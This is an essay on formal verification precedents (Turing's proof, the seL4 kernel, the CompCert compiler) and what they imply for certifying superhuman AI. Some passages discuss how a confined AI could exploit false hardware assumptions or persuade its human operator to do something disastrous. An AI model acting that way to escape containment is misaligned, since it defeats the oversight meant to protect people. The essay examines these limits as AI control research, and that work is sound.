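# Precedents for human guarantees about systems that outperform their designers

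## Guarantees, specifications and what it means to outperform a designer

Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers and mathematicians have proved things about machines that do what their makers cannot. They have proved that the core of an operating system behaves as its designers specified, that a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, and that anyone who broke certain ciphers could also solve mathematical problems that experts believe are infeasible to solve. Control engineers have calculated how much an aircraft's behaviour can differ from their equations before its computers lose control of it, and game theorists have computed strategies that no opponent can beat by more than a known amount. Each of these results is a guarantee, which here means a statement about a system's behaviour that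 is proved from stated assumptions. A long track record or an expert's confidence may be good evidence, but neither is a guarantee in this sense.

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what humans intend, want to know whether human theory could certify an AI more capable than any human. These cases are relevant because people certified the systems without being able to match their performance. The cases' value as evidence depends on how each system outperforms people, and "outperforms" can mean at least three different things.

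### Speed, coverage and skill

The simplest way a system can outperform its designer is by being faster. A flight-control computer corrects an unstable aircraft sooner than a pilot could react. A person with the equations, a pencil and enough time could do the same calculations, but not fast enough to keep the aircraft under control.

A system can also handle more cases than anyone could ever check. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. A schoolchild could do any one of these multiplications, but there are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 million billion, which is far more than a person could work through. Even the circuit, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years to try them all. It would be used on only a tiny fraction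 of those pairs in its working life, but nobody could tell in advance which ones, so its users needed it to multiply every pair correctly.

Skill is harder to define. Roughly, a system outperforms its makers in skill when it finds better answers or moves than they would. Skill and speed overlap, since a chess program's makers could in principle work through its search by hand over some thousands of years. In practice, though, they cannot foresee its moves or rely on their own judgement of the position to tell whether a move is good.

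People may be able to predict what such a system will achieve without predicting how it will act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, illustrates this in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky could not predict Kasparov's moves against a lesser grandmaster, but he could predict with some confidence that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through a strange city cannot predict a single turn but can predict that they will arrive. The visitor can do this by knowing what the friend wants and trusting that the friend plans well and knows the roads.

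The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Kasparov, were in a similar position. According to *Vingean reflection*, a page on the Alignment Forum, they approved its design without knowing what moves it would make, because they understood how it searched through possible sequences of moves and could see that the search aimed at winning. Their belief in the design was well founded, but they had not proved that Deep Blue would win.

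Kasparov and the driver are goal-directed systems, meaning they model their surroundings and choose actions based on the outcomes they expect. Deep Blue was one too, if we count the chessboard as its surroundings. The superhuman AI that worries alignment researchers would also be goal-directed, but its surroundings would be the whole world.

Most of the famous precedents involve speed and coverage but very little skill. The operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert carry out procedures that their programmers understood completely, on more inputs than anyone could check and far faster than anyone could follow. Collision-avoidance software similarly has to cover a huge range of possible encounters, with little time to respond. The unstable aircraft is mainly a case of speed. Game-playing programs do involve skill, as do solvers that search for answers to mathematical problems their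 makers could not solve. The program that checks a solver's answer needs only speed and coverage, even if the solver has considerable skill. Ciphers fit this scheme awkwardly. A cipher handles more keys and messages than anyone could try, but any superior skill belongs to the attacker, and designers want a guarantee that holds against attackers cleverer than themselves.

### Testing and proof

Klein and colleagues (2010), in *seL4*, illustrate the limits of testing with one line of the programming language C:

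`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

The three variables are ordinary C integers. Suppose a tester tries x = 4, y = 2, which runs the second division, and then x = 8, y = 16, which runs the first. Every branch has now run once, so a test coverage tool would report 100%. But the program still divides −1 by 0 in the second branch when x = 0 and y = −1, and in the first when x = −1 and y = 0.

Klein and colleagues wrote their one-line example to illustrate overlooked bugs and count two remaining in it, but there is a further kind. The Software Engineering Institute points out in its coding rules for C that dividing the smallest representable integer by −1 overflows, because the answer is one larger than the largest representable integer, and the C standard leaves the result undefined. With 32-bit integers, x = −2,147,483,648 and y = −1 cause this fault in the first branch, and swapping them causes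 it in the second. The kernel proof does rule out overflow.

A machine that ran a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to test all 2<sup>64</sup> pairs of 32-bit integers. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that none are left. Strictly speaking, that is too strong, because testing every input in a finite set does amount to a proof, as Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. Dijkstra knew this, as the multiplier example shows, but he objected that the finite sets are hopelessly large.

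Someone who wants a proof starts with the divisions and works out what would make each one safe. The divisor must not be zero, and the operation must not be the smallest integer divided by −1. In the first branch, the only available fact is x < y, which does not exclude y = 0, so the proof gets stuck at a step that points to the inputs that fail. If x and y are both required to be positive, both conditions can be proved for all of the roughly 4.6 billion billion remaining pairs without running the program.

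Loops need one more idea, because a loop may run any number of times. Alan Turing supplied it in a talk called "Checking a large routine", which Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8* dates to 24 June 1949, at the inaugural conference of Cambridge's EDSAC computer. Turing's program computed the factorial n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only addition. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, gives a version that a computer can check. The program keeps a counter r, which starts at 0, and a running result u, which starts at 1. The proof rests on a fact that holds before and after every pass through the main loop, called an invariant:

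- r lies between 0 and n, and u = r!.

The invariant, u = r!, is true at the start, since 0! = 1. Each pass increases r by one and replaces u with the factorial of the new r, so if the invariant was true before the pass, it is true afterwards. The loop must end, because n − r is a whole number that falls by one on each pass and cannot drop below zero. It ends when r = n, so u = n! for every n.

The argument works only because the person making it can look inside the program, as Dijkstra insisted. People who treat a mechanism as a black box can only sample its behaviour, and whether anyone can demonstrate its correctness depends on its internal structure as well as its behaviour.

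### Specifications and the trusted base

A proof of correctness shows that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the system is supposed to do. The specification for Turing's routine is one line, requiring the result to equal n! for any n of zero or more. The specification for an operating-system kernel is a long document in formal logic. Both describe what the program should achieve and leave open how it does so.

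The specification can be wrong, or can fail to capture what somebody wanted. With positive inputs, the C fragment provably never divides by zero and never overflows. But C throws away the remainder when it divides integers, so a smaller positive number divided by a larger one gives 0, and the program returns 1 when x and y are equal and 0 in every other case. If the programmer wanted the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, the program is useless, even though the proof that it never crashes is still valid. Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979), in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, separated errors in a program's implementation from errors in its specification. Proving that a program meets its specification removes only implementation errors. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* gives the same warning about seL4, saying that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have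 stated, not necessarily what you mean".

A proof's conclusion also applies only when its assumptions hold. Turing's argument assumes exact arithmetic on whole numbers of any size. In *A large routine*, Wiedijk rewrites the program in C with ordinary integers, and on a machine where these have 32 bits, the result no longer fits once n reaches 13. The reasoning is correct, but the machine doesn't meet one of its assumptions. Dijkstra advised writing down at the start which properties of the machine's arithmetic a proof relies on, so that others can check whether a particular machine has them.

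The trusted base is everything a proof assumes without proving. It might include the processor, the software that starts the machine, or a runtime (the supporting code a programming language needs to run). Security engineers use the similar term "trusted computing base" more narrowly, for the parts of a system that could bypass its security. In either sense, a smaller base is better because an undetected fault anywhere in it can invalidate the guarantee.

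The trusted base also includes the proof checker, a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If the checker is sound, a proof it accepts can be trusted even if it runs to hundreds of thousands of lines and came from tired people or unreliable search software. Klein and colleagues estimate that a second, independent checker would need only a few hundred lines of code. The team at Trustworthy Systems advises anyone who doubts the kernel proof to worry about its assumptions first. Logic cannot prove some of these assumptions because they concern the physical world, where a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory.

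### Why the halting problem does not rule guarantees out

Two well-known results give reason to doubt that such guarantees are possible in general. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any question about what programs compute, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

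*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI. Suppose a verifier could inspect any AI model and correctly report whether its outputs are always acceptable. An adversary could then build a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and produces an unacceptable output exactly when the verdict is "safe". The verifier would be wrong about that model, so no verifier can be right about all models.

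The result rules out a single method that works for every program, but an engineer with one program to certify doesn't need such a method. Turing himself gave a proof in a 1949 talk that a particular program stops. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, points out that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary program multiplies correctly, but engineers still build chips that do, because they restrict themselves to designs they can understand. Civil engineers likewise choose one bridge that they can say will carry a 30-ton lorry, with a margin, and never have to say which of all possible structures would.

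Melo and colleagues describe a simple design of this kind for AI. A function checks each output of any model that is sure to stop, and the system substitutes a harmless default whenever the output fails the check. The combined system therefore passes the check on every input, even if nobody understands the model. This guarantee is only as good as the check, and a system that falls back on the default too often may not be much use.

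Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this only covers fixed systems. People can in principle certify a specific finite system, Gumbau Mezquita grants, though sometimes only with a hopelessly large amount of computation, but the difficulty returns when systems rewrite themselves. According to the paper's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary system, whether its next modification will preserve its safety. The theorem assumes, however, that the rule by which systems modify themselves turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. That assumption fails if the rule allows only changes that come with a sound proof that they preserve safety, because then no safe system ever becomes unsafe. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes self-modification on roughly these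 terms. It is unclear whether an AI could improve itself very far under so strict a rule, and the theorem does not settle that question.

So the general limits leave room for guarantees about systems designed with proof in mind. That condition is substantial, because some safe programs have no proof of safety that anyone could find, and an engineer who insists on proof has to give up those programs and whatever they do well.

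### The inference from these cases, and what to ask of each

People have certified systems that they could not match in speed, coverage or, occasionally, skill, by reasoning about how the systems were built rather than competing with them or checking each output. Perhaps they could therefore certify a superhuman AI, which they also could not match. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want proofs of safety for advanced AI, while Gumbau Mezquita denies that a fully general AI could have a lasting proof of safety. The modest reading of the inference from these precedents to AI, that being outperformed does not in itself prevent proof, already looks right on the evidence of Dijkstra's multiplier. The ambitious reading, that people could certify a superhuman AI, requires the AI to resemble the precedents in whatever made their proofs possible. Five questions help to check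 this resemblance case by case.

1. What did people prove? The absence of crashes is a much weaker result than agreement with a full specification, and neither is the same as safety.
2. About what object? A theorem may concern a flow chart, source code, the instructions a processor runs, or a set of equations that stands in for an aircraft. Turing's theorem was about a flow chart with perfect arithmetic, and it did not carry over unchanged to C.
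3. Under which assumptions? These include the trusted base, and in cryptography they include unproved beliefs about which problems are hard.
4. Against which adversary? The worst that Turing's routine can meet is an awkward value of n. A kernel has to withstand hostile programs, and a cipher has to withstand people with money and time who want to break it. A guarantee covers only the kinds of attack that its model includes.
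5. Who supplied the specification? Mathematics supplied the definition of a factorial, and the rules of chess define a win. The designers of a kernel wrote theirs by hand. For AI, Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written the function that judges outputs, and they name the writing of it as the main difficulty in practice.

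## The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel

An operating system shares one computer among many programs. Its kernel is the part that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where software can access all memory and every device. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks them from memory they are not allowed to use. Nothing restricts the kernel in this way, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage, and an attacker who takes it over controls every program on the machine.

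Mainstream operating systems are too large to be free of such bugs. Heiser (2026), in a magazine article also titled *seL4*, concludes that systems with tens of millions of lines of code contain thousands of faults, based on a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. That looks about right, since OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run of an AI system in 2026 found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that would let someone with limited access to a machine gain more.

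A microkernel keeps only the code that has to run in privileged mode. seL4 provides threads (separate strands of execution), separate regions of memory for different programs, messages between programs, and handling of interrupts, which are signals from devices that need attention. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The version its designers first verified had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written instruction by instruction for a particular processor. Small size makes a complete proof feasible, but it does not make a kernel correct, and Heiser notes that several commercial microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the seL4 team completed its proof on 29 July 2009.

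### From specification to C code

The team worked in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. They gave it three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each kernel operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. It came from a prototype that the designers wrote in Haskell, a programming language whose programs resemble mathematical definitions. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed, together with a precise model of what C programs mean.

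The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code differ. Suppose a navigation thread and a logging thread are ready to run, while a camera thread is waiting for data. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any ready thread, so either navigation or logging is correct. It also allows the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification keeps threads in queues by priority, picks from the highest-priority queue that has a ready thread, and takes turns among threads of equal priority. If navigation has a higher priority than logging, navigation runs. The C code makes the same choice using arrays and pointers.

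What the team proved about these layers is refinement, meaning that the more abstract description allows everything the more detailed system can do. Their method, forward simulation, needs a relation R between detailed states and the abstract states they stand for. For the scheduler, R would pair a particular arrangement of queues in memory with an abstract state in which the same threads are ready. Anything that user programs can see must be identical on both sides. The team then had to prove one statement for every kind of step:

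- If R relates a detailed state s to an abstract state σ, and the detailed system can move from s to s′, then the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ such that R relates s′ to σ′.

In the example, the C code moves to a state where the navigation thread is running. The abstract system can make a matching move because navigation is among its permitted choices. If a bug made the C code run the camera thread instead, no abstract move would match, and the proof would fail at that step. Each matching step ends in a pair of related states, so the same argument applies to the next step and, by repetition, to runs of any length, much as Turing's invariant covered any number of passes through a loop.

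The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. They could then prove further facts about the abstract specification, which is much easier to reason about than the code, and transfer them to the code. For example, they showed that every call to the kernel eventually finishes.

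A loose specification also allows some bad systems. A kernel that always ran the idle thread would be useless, but it would satisfy the abstract specification of the scheduler. The executable specification excludes it by fixing the priority rule. Someone who is counting on priorities therefore needs to know which specification is meant when they hear that seL4 "meets its specification".

Most of the labour went into invariants, which are properties that every operation in the kernel must preserve. For example, the scheduler's queues duplicate information in each thread's own record, so the proof has to show that the two always agree, even after operations that have nothing to do with scheduling. Klein and colleagues report that the first refinement took almost three times as much effort as the second, and that 80% of the effort on the first went into invariants.

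The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Of these, 11 were specific to seL4 and 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and programming the kernel took only about two and a half person-years. The team expected that a second kernel of the same kind would need about 8 person-years in total, roughly twice a standard estimate for writing such a kernel without a proof.

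The first refinement led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, around half of which corrected mistakes in the design or algorithms. The second exposed 160 bugs in the C code. Most were slips, such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. Testing, early use of the kernel and automatic code analysis found only 16 of the 160.

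### Programs that may do anything

The proof accounts for user programs without anyone having to analyse them. In the model, a running user program can change any memory it has access to, in any way, and then call the kernel with any arguments. The theorem holds in all these cases, which include buggy and malicious behaviour, as Klein and colleagues point out.

So the guarantee also holds for programs more intelligent than the people who wrote the kernel. However a program chooses its next action, the kernel receives only a pattern of bits in memory and a call with some arguments, and the proof covers every such pattern and call. The theorem holds without any limit on the program's intelligence or planning time, whereas security proofs for most ciphers have to limit how much computation an attacker can perform.

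People can confine a program without understanding it or predicting what it will do. I think this would be the most encouraging feature of the seL4 case for anyone interested in superhuman AI, if it stood alone.

Confinement requires more than a correct implementation, because a specification could allow one program to overwrite another. The team also had to prove that seL4's specification does not allow this.

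### Security properties and machine code

A program on seL4 can act on a thread, a region of memory or a message channel only if it has a capability, which is a token that identifies the object and gives certain rights over it. The kernel keeps the tokens, so programs cannot forge them. An engineer sets up a system by deciding which programs get which capabilities at the start. The later security theorems concern what can happen from then on:

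- **Authority confinement:** no program ever gains more authority than the access policy predicts.
- **Integrity:** no program can change data without permission.
- **Confidentiality:** no program can learn information without permission.
- **Availability:** no program can interfere with another's access to resources.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* illustrates integrity with two components, A and B.

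If A's only right over B is to send it messages, A can change at most its own state, B's message buffer and the record of whether B's thread is waiting. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that this limit holds whatever A does, including any calls it makes to the kernel.

Availability depends on an unusual design choice, which is that seL4 never sets aside memory for its own use after it starts. A program that requests something that uses kernel memory, such as a new thread, has to supply the memory from its own share, so it cannot starve other programs by exhausting the kernel's supply.

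Confidentiality was harder to prove for the code because the loose specification lets the scheduler run either navigation or logging. A kernel that ran navigation when some secret bit was 0, and logging when it was 1, would meet that specification but reveal the bit to anyone watching. A proof of confidentiality therefore has to restrict the scheduler's choice. For years the seL4 proof required a fixed timetable for groups of programs, which developers had to build into the kernel. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, reported that it had extended the proof to timetables that a system can load while running.

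The 2009 theorem was about C code, but processors run machine code, so the compiler GCC, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, was still in the trusted base. The team built a tool to prove that the machine code GCC produced for the kernel does what the C code means, rather than proving the whole compiler correct, as CompCert's developers did with theirs. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result for two processor families, the 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the RISC-V proof as the first of its kind for a 64-bit processor. On processors without this proof, the compiler is still in the trusted base.

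### Helicopters, drones and cars

In 2013, professional attackers working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, broke into the computers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter. They could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer, which handles communications and navigation, to run on seL4.

They began by moving the existing software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as an ordinary program. This did not make the system safer, but it let them split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the most important parts, including communications and encryption, as small separate programs. They left the camera software on an ordinary copy of Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities.

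In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. In 2021, DARPA invited visitors at the DEF CON hacker conference to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system, which ran on seL4. The carmaker NIO has used the kernel in electric cars since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60.

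The theorem shows that the kernel keeps programs apart if certain assumptions hold. These attacks tested whether those assumptions held on a real machine. They also tested whether the engineers had divided the software in the right places, which the theorem does not cover. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter was still informal. A failed attack by skilled people is only weak evidence that a far more capable attacker would also fail.

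### Assumptions and limits in 2026

Every partly verified system has a verification boundary, the line between code that a machine-checked proof covers and code that it does not. In seL4, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the management of caches (small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data) lie outside the proof. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that people review these parts thoroughly by hand, but that faults may remain.

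The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes a missing check in cache maintenance that could let a program crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. The flaw, which the notes rate as critical, was present in every earlier version, including configurations with a full proof. The program would have needed unusually broad rights over memory, which seL4's two standard frameworks for building systems do not grant. The theorem covers every call that any program could make, but only within a model in which cache maintenance never disturbs the kernel. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems fixed in that release.

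A program that outperforms the kernel's designers still can't violate the properties they proved as long as the proof's assumptions hold, but it may well be better than they are at finding places where those assumptions are false.

There are more such places in the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring locations it isn't allowed to access. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proof assumes that they are absent or behave properly. Many computers have a unit that can restrict these devices, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* says that none of the verified configurations take it into account.

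The confidentiality theorem also leaves out timing channels. Two programs that share a cache can affect each other's speed, so one may be able to infer what the other has been doing by timing its own memory accesses. The processor model doesn't include how long operations take, so the proof cannot exclude such leaks. Work on preventing them continues, and in July Sison (2026) still presented this as a verification problem in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*.

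The proofs also apply only to a single processor core, although most modern machines have several. Proofcraft is extending them to a design in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. Until recently, the proofs also did not cover the kernel's controls on processor time. These can restrict a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, for example, so that it never delays the software steering a vehicle. In March 2026, Heiser described the version of seL4 with these controls as unverified and expected a proof in 2027. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for that version on RISC-V in June and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm. In August, it also completed a proof of confidentiality for the standard kernel on 64-bit Arm.

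Guarantees can also lapse. In 2011, researchers calculated upper bounds on how long seL4's operations could take on a particular Arm processor. According to Sillitoe's *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026), the analysis had become unusable by about 2017 because nobody was maintaining one of the tools it needed and sound figures for the processor's speed were no longer available. The mathematics was still correct, but it described hardware that people had largely stopped using. Researchers have now revived the analysis for RISC-V.

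### Where the comparison with AI fails

The designers of seL4 designed it so that they could prove it correct. They disabled interrupts while the kernel runs, except at a few chosen points, to avoid reasoning about several things happening at once. They left decisions about allocating memory to user programs, so they had to verify only the mechanism that carries out those decisions. The programmers gave up some common features of C, including calls through function pointers. Developers of large neural networks produce their systems by training and have no comparable list of invariants that explains why the result works.

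Size is another difficulty, because Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long as seL4's would take about a hundred times the work, or roughly 1,100 person-years instead of 11. Splitting a system into k independent modules could in theory divide the work by k, but the parts of a microkernel depend on each other too heavily for this to help much.

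Changing the kernel can also take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues found that small optimisations took little work to reverify, and that a simple new kernel call took less than a person-week. But when they added a faster way for programs to reply to messages, which changed less than 5% of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year. The new feature broke assumptions about capabilities that much of the existing proof relied on. Developers who retrain or update an AI system every few months could face that much work each time, since they have little control over which parts of its behaviour change.

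These costs date from when people wrote the proofs, and they are falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to verify the library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than 30 times as many as the original seL4 proof. That proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code. A proof checker cannot verify that those lines match what people intended, so the specification becomes a larger share of the problem as proofs become easier to produce.

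seL4 helps least with specifying what a goal-directed AI should do. The kernel limits what a confined program can reach, but its theorems do not cover whether the program's permitted actions are good. On the helicopter, seL4 could stop the camera software from sending commands to the flight computer. If the mission software, which was allowed to send them, had sent a command to fly into a hillside, the kernel would have delivered it correctly. If someone ran a superhuman AI on seL4 with only a text channel to a human operator, the kernel could stop it from writing to other programs' memory, as long as the assumptions held, but not from persuading the operator to do something disastrous.

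Removing the text channel would eliminate that danger, but it would also eliminate most of the reasons for running the AI. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges a similar limit in ordinary systems. Its method works when separating components is enough to secure the property people want, and it becomes less useful as more depends on the behaviour of large trusted components. An AI that people relied on to choose good actions would be a very large trusted component.

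## The proof that the CompCert compiler preserves meaning

CompCert's developers proved that their C compiler is itself correct. Their theorem covers every program it compiles, whereas the seL4 team checked GCC's translation of a single program.

An optimising compiler translates a program and rewrites it to run faster, for example by dropping calculations whose results are never used. Its designers choose every rewriting rule, but they cannot foresee the programs other people will write or how the rules will combine on them. Nobody could test a compiler on every C program, even in principle, because C programs can be of any length, whereas Dijkstra's multiplier had a huge but finite number of inputs.

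Compiler bugs are also hard to notice. A version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a five-line function that compared 1 with 255, so the function reported that 1 was greater. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) give this as a typical example in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. The source code was correct, so a programmer could not have found the fault by reading it or proving it correct.

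### The theorem

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes the proof. It is about a program's observable behaviour, which means the sequence of input and output operations the program performs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something that C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. In its general form, the theorem covers every source program S and compiled program C:

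- If the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and no possible behaviour of S goes wrong, then every observable behaviour of C is also a possible behaviour of S.

The theorem allows S to have behaviours that C lacks, because a program written in the C language can have more than one correct behaviour. In `f() + g()`, the language lets the compiler call either function first. If `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", the compiled program may print "ab" or "ba", but not "aa". The relation between S and C is the same kind as refinement in the seL4 proof.

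The theorem gives no protection when the source program goes wrong. If the one-line division example from the seL4 paper runs with y = 0 in its first branch, the source program has no defined behaviour for the compiled program to match.

The compiler may also stop with an error. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so developers have to use ordinary testing to find out whether theirs accepts the programs people want to compile. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, observable behaviour doesn't include execution time or memory use, so a compiled program could be correct but too slow to steer an aircraft.

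If engineers have proved that every behaviour of their source program meets some specification, the theorem implies that the compiled program meets it too, so they don't need a new proof about the machine code. This is mostly what they want from the theorem.

### One proof for each pass

CompCert translates a program in a series of steps called passes. The 2009 version had 14 passes, with eight intermediate languages between C and the assembly language of the PowerPC processor. One early pass replaces C's different kinds of loop with one simple kind. Later passes choose processor instructions, decide where to keep each variable, and lay out the program's working memory.

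Leroy and his colleagues gave each language a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every program in it does. They could then prove separately that each pass preserves behaviour. Suppose one pass turns a source program S into an intermediate program I, and the next turns I into the compiled program C. If S never goes wrong, the proof for the first pass shows that I behaves only as S allows, so I never goes wrong either. The proof for the second pass therefore applies to I and shows that C behaves only as I allows, and so only as S allows. The same reasoning extends to any number of passes.

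Within a pass, the proof can follow the structure of the language. To show that the compiler handles `a + b` correctly, the developers assume that it handles the smaller expressions `a` and `b` correctly and then reason only about the addition. Programs of any size are built from the same limited set of constructs, so a finite proof can cover every program.

The developers wrote the proof and most of the compiler in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Leroy says the main advantage of using Coq for both was that they could reason about the compiler's functions directly, without first connecting a separate program to its logical description. Of the 42,000 lines of Coq, 14% were the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the languages, and 76% were proof. The work took about three person-years, compared with about 20 for seL4. On a small set of benchmarks, CompCert's compiled programs ran 12%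 slower than GCC's at the second optimisation level and more than twice as fast as GCC's without optimisation.

### Unproved search with a proved checker

Some compiler passes have to search for a good answer, and a complex search procedure can be very hard to prove correct. Leroy describes an alternative in which the developers leave the search unproved and write a checker that compares the search's result with the original program. They prove that whenever the checker accepts a result, that result preserves the program's behaviour. If the checker rejects the result, compilation stops, so the combined pass satisfies the theorem however bad the search is.

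CompCert does this for register allocation. A processor has a small number of registers, which are storage places it can reach very quickly. Programs usually have far more variables than that, so the compiler has to decide which of them can share a register. Take a program with four steps:

1. Read a number into a.
2. Set b to a + 1.
3. Set c to b × 2.
4. Print b + c.

The program never uses a after step 2, so b can reuse a's register. But b and c need different registers, because step 4 uses both. If the input is 5, then b is 6, c is 12 and the program should print 18. An allocator that put b and c in the same register would overwrite b in step 3, and the program would print 24.

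The compiler represents these conflicts as a graph, with a point for each variable and a line between any two that conflict. Assigning registers then amounts to colouring the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Variables that don't fit go into slower memory. Graph colouring is NP-hard, and computer scientists believe no method for solving such problems is fast in every case. Checking a colouring is easy because each line needs to be checked only once.

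In the 2009 version, the developers proved that the graph contained every conflict that mattered. They left the colouring procedure unproved, and wrote a proved checker for its results. The checker tests three conditions:

- No two conflicting variables share a location.
- No variable occupies a register that it conflicts with. (Some registers lose their contents during a function call, for example.)
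- Every variable is in a location of the right type, integer or floating-point.

Leroy then proved that these conditions are enough. The proof relates each state of the original program to a state of the compiled one in which every variable the program will still use has the same value as its assigned location. In the example, b must match its register after step 2, but a no longer has to match anything. Each step preserves this relation if the colouring passes the check. CompCert 2.0, released in June 2013, extended the approach with a new register allocator that relies on checking its results afterwards.

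The proof doesn't depend on how the allocator found its colouring, so the guarantee would be the same whether the allocator was a crude heuristic or something far more skilled than its programmers. Mathematicians take the same approach when they let software search for proofs that a small program then checks.

The proof assumes that the unproved code, like a function in Coq, always returns the same result for the same input, but that code could return a different result each time. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, show with a toy example that such a mismatch can make a proved statement false when the program runs. They think this is unlikely to cause trouble in CompCert, but note that it isn't obviously impossible.

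### The Csmith experiment

Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Each generated program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums, so they didn't need to know the correct one. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly at fault.

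For this to work, each random program must have only one correct result. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and 52 further situations in which a compiler may choose between options. Csmith therefore analyses each program while generating it and discards unsafe pieces. It also inserts runtime checks, such as guards against overflow.

Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 groups of compiler developers. These included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler system. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and also silently produced wrong code.

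CompCert 1.6 miscompiled a function whose only line was `return -1 <= (1 && x);`. The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1, but the compiled version returned 0. It had evidently compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into a very large value. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the unverified code that prepared a C program for the first proved pass. Partly because of these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover the number conversions involved.

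Two more bugs came from a gap in the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the offset −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field cannot hold anything below −32,768. The developers had left this limit out because they expected the assembler, which converts assembly language into machine code, to catch such values. The assembler did catch them, so the bugs did not result in faulty programs.

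By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong code. Yang and colleagues had searched for the equivalent of about six years on one processor. They had found errors in the optimising passes of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's.

This is good evidence for the proof's assumption that the formal descriptions of C and of the processors were accurate. But the experiment didn't test how CompCert handles floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, among other things, because Csmith didn't generate them at the time.

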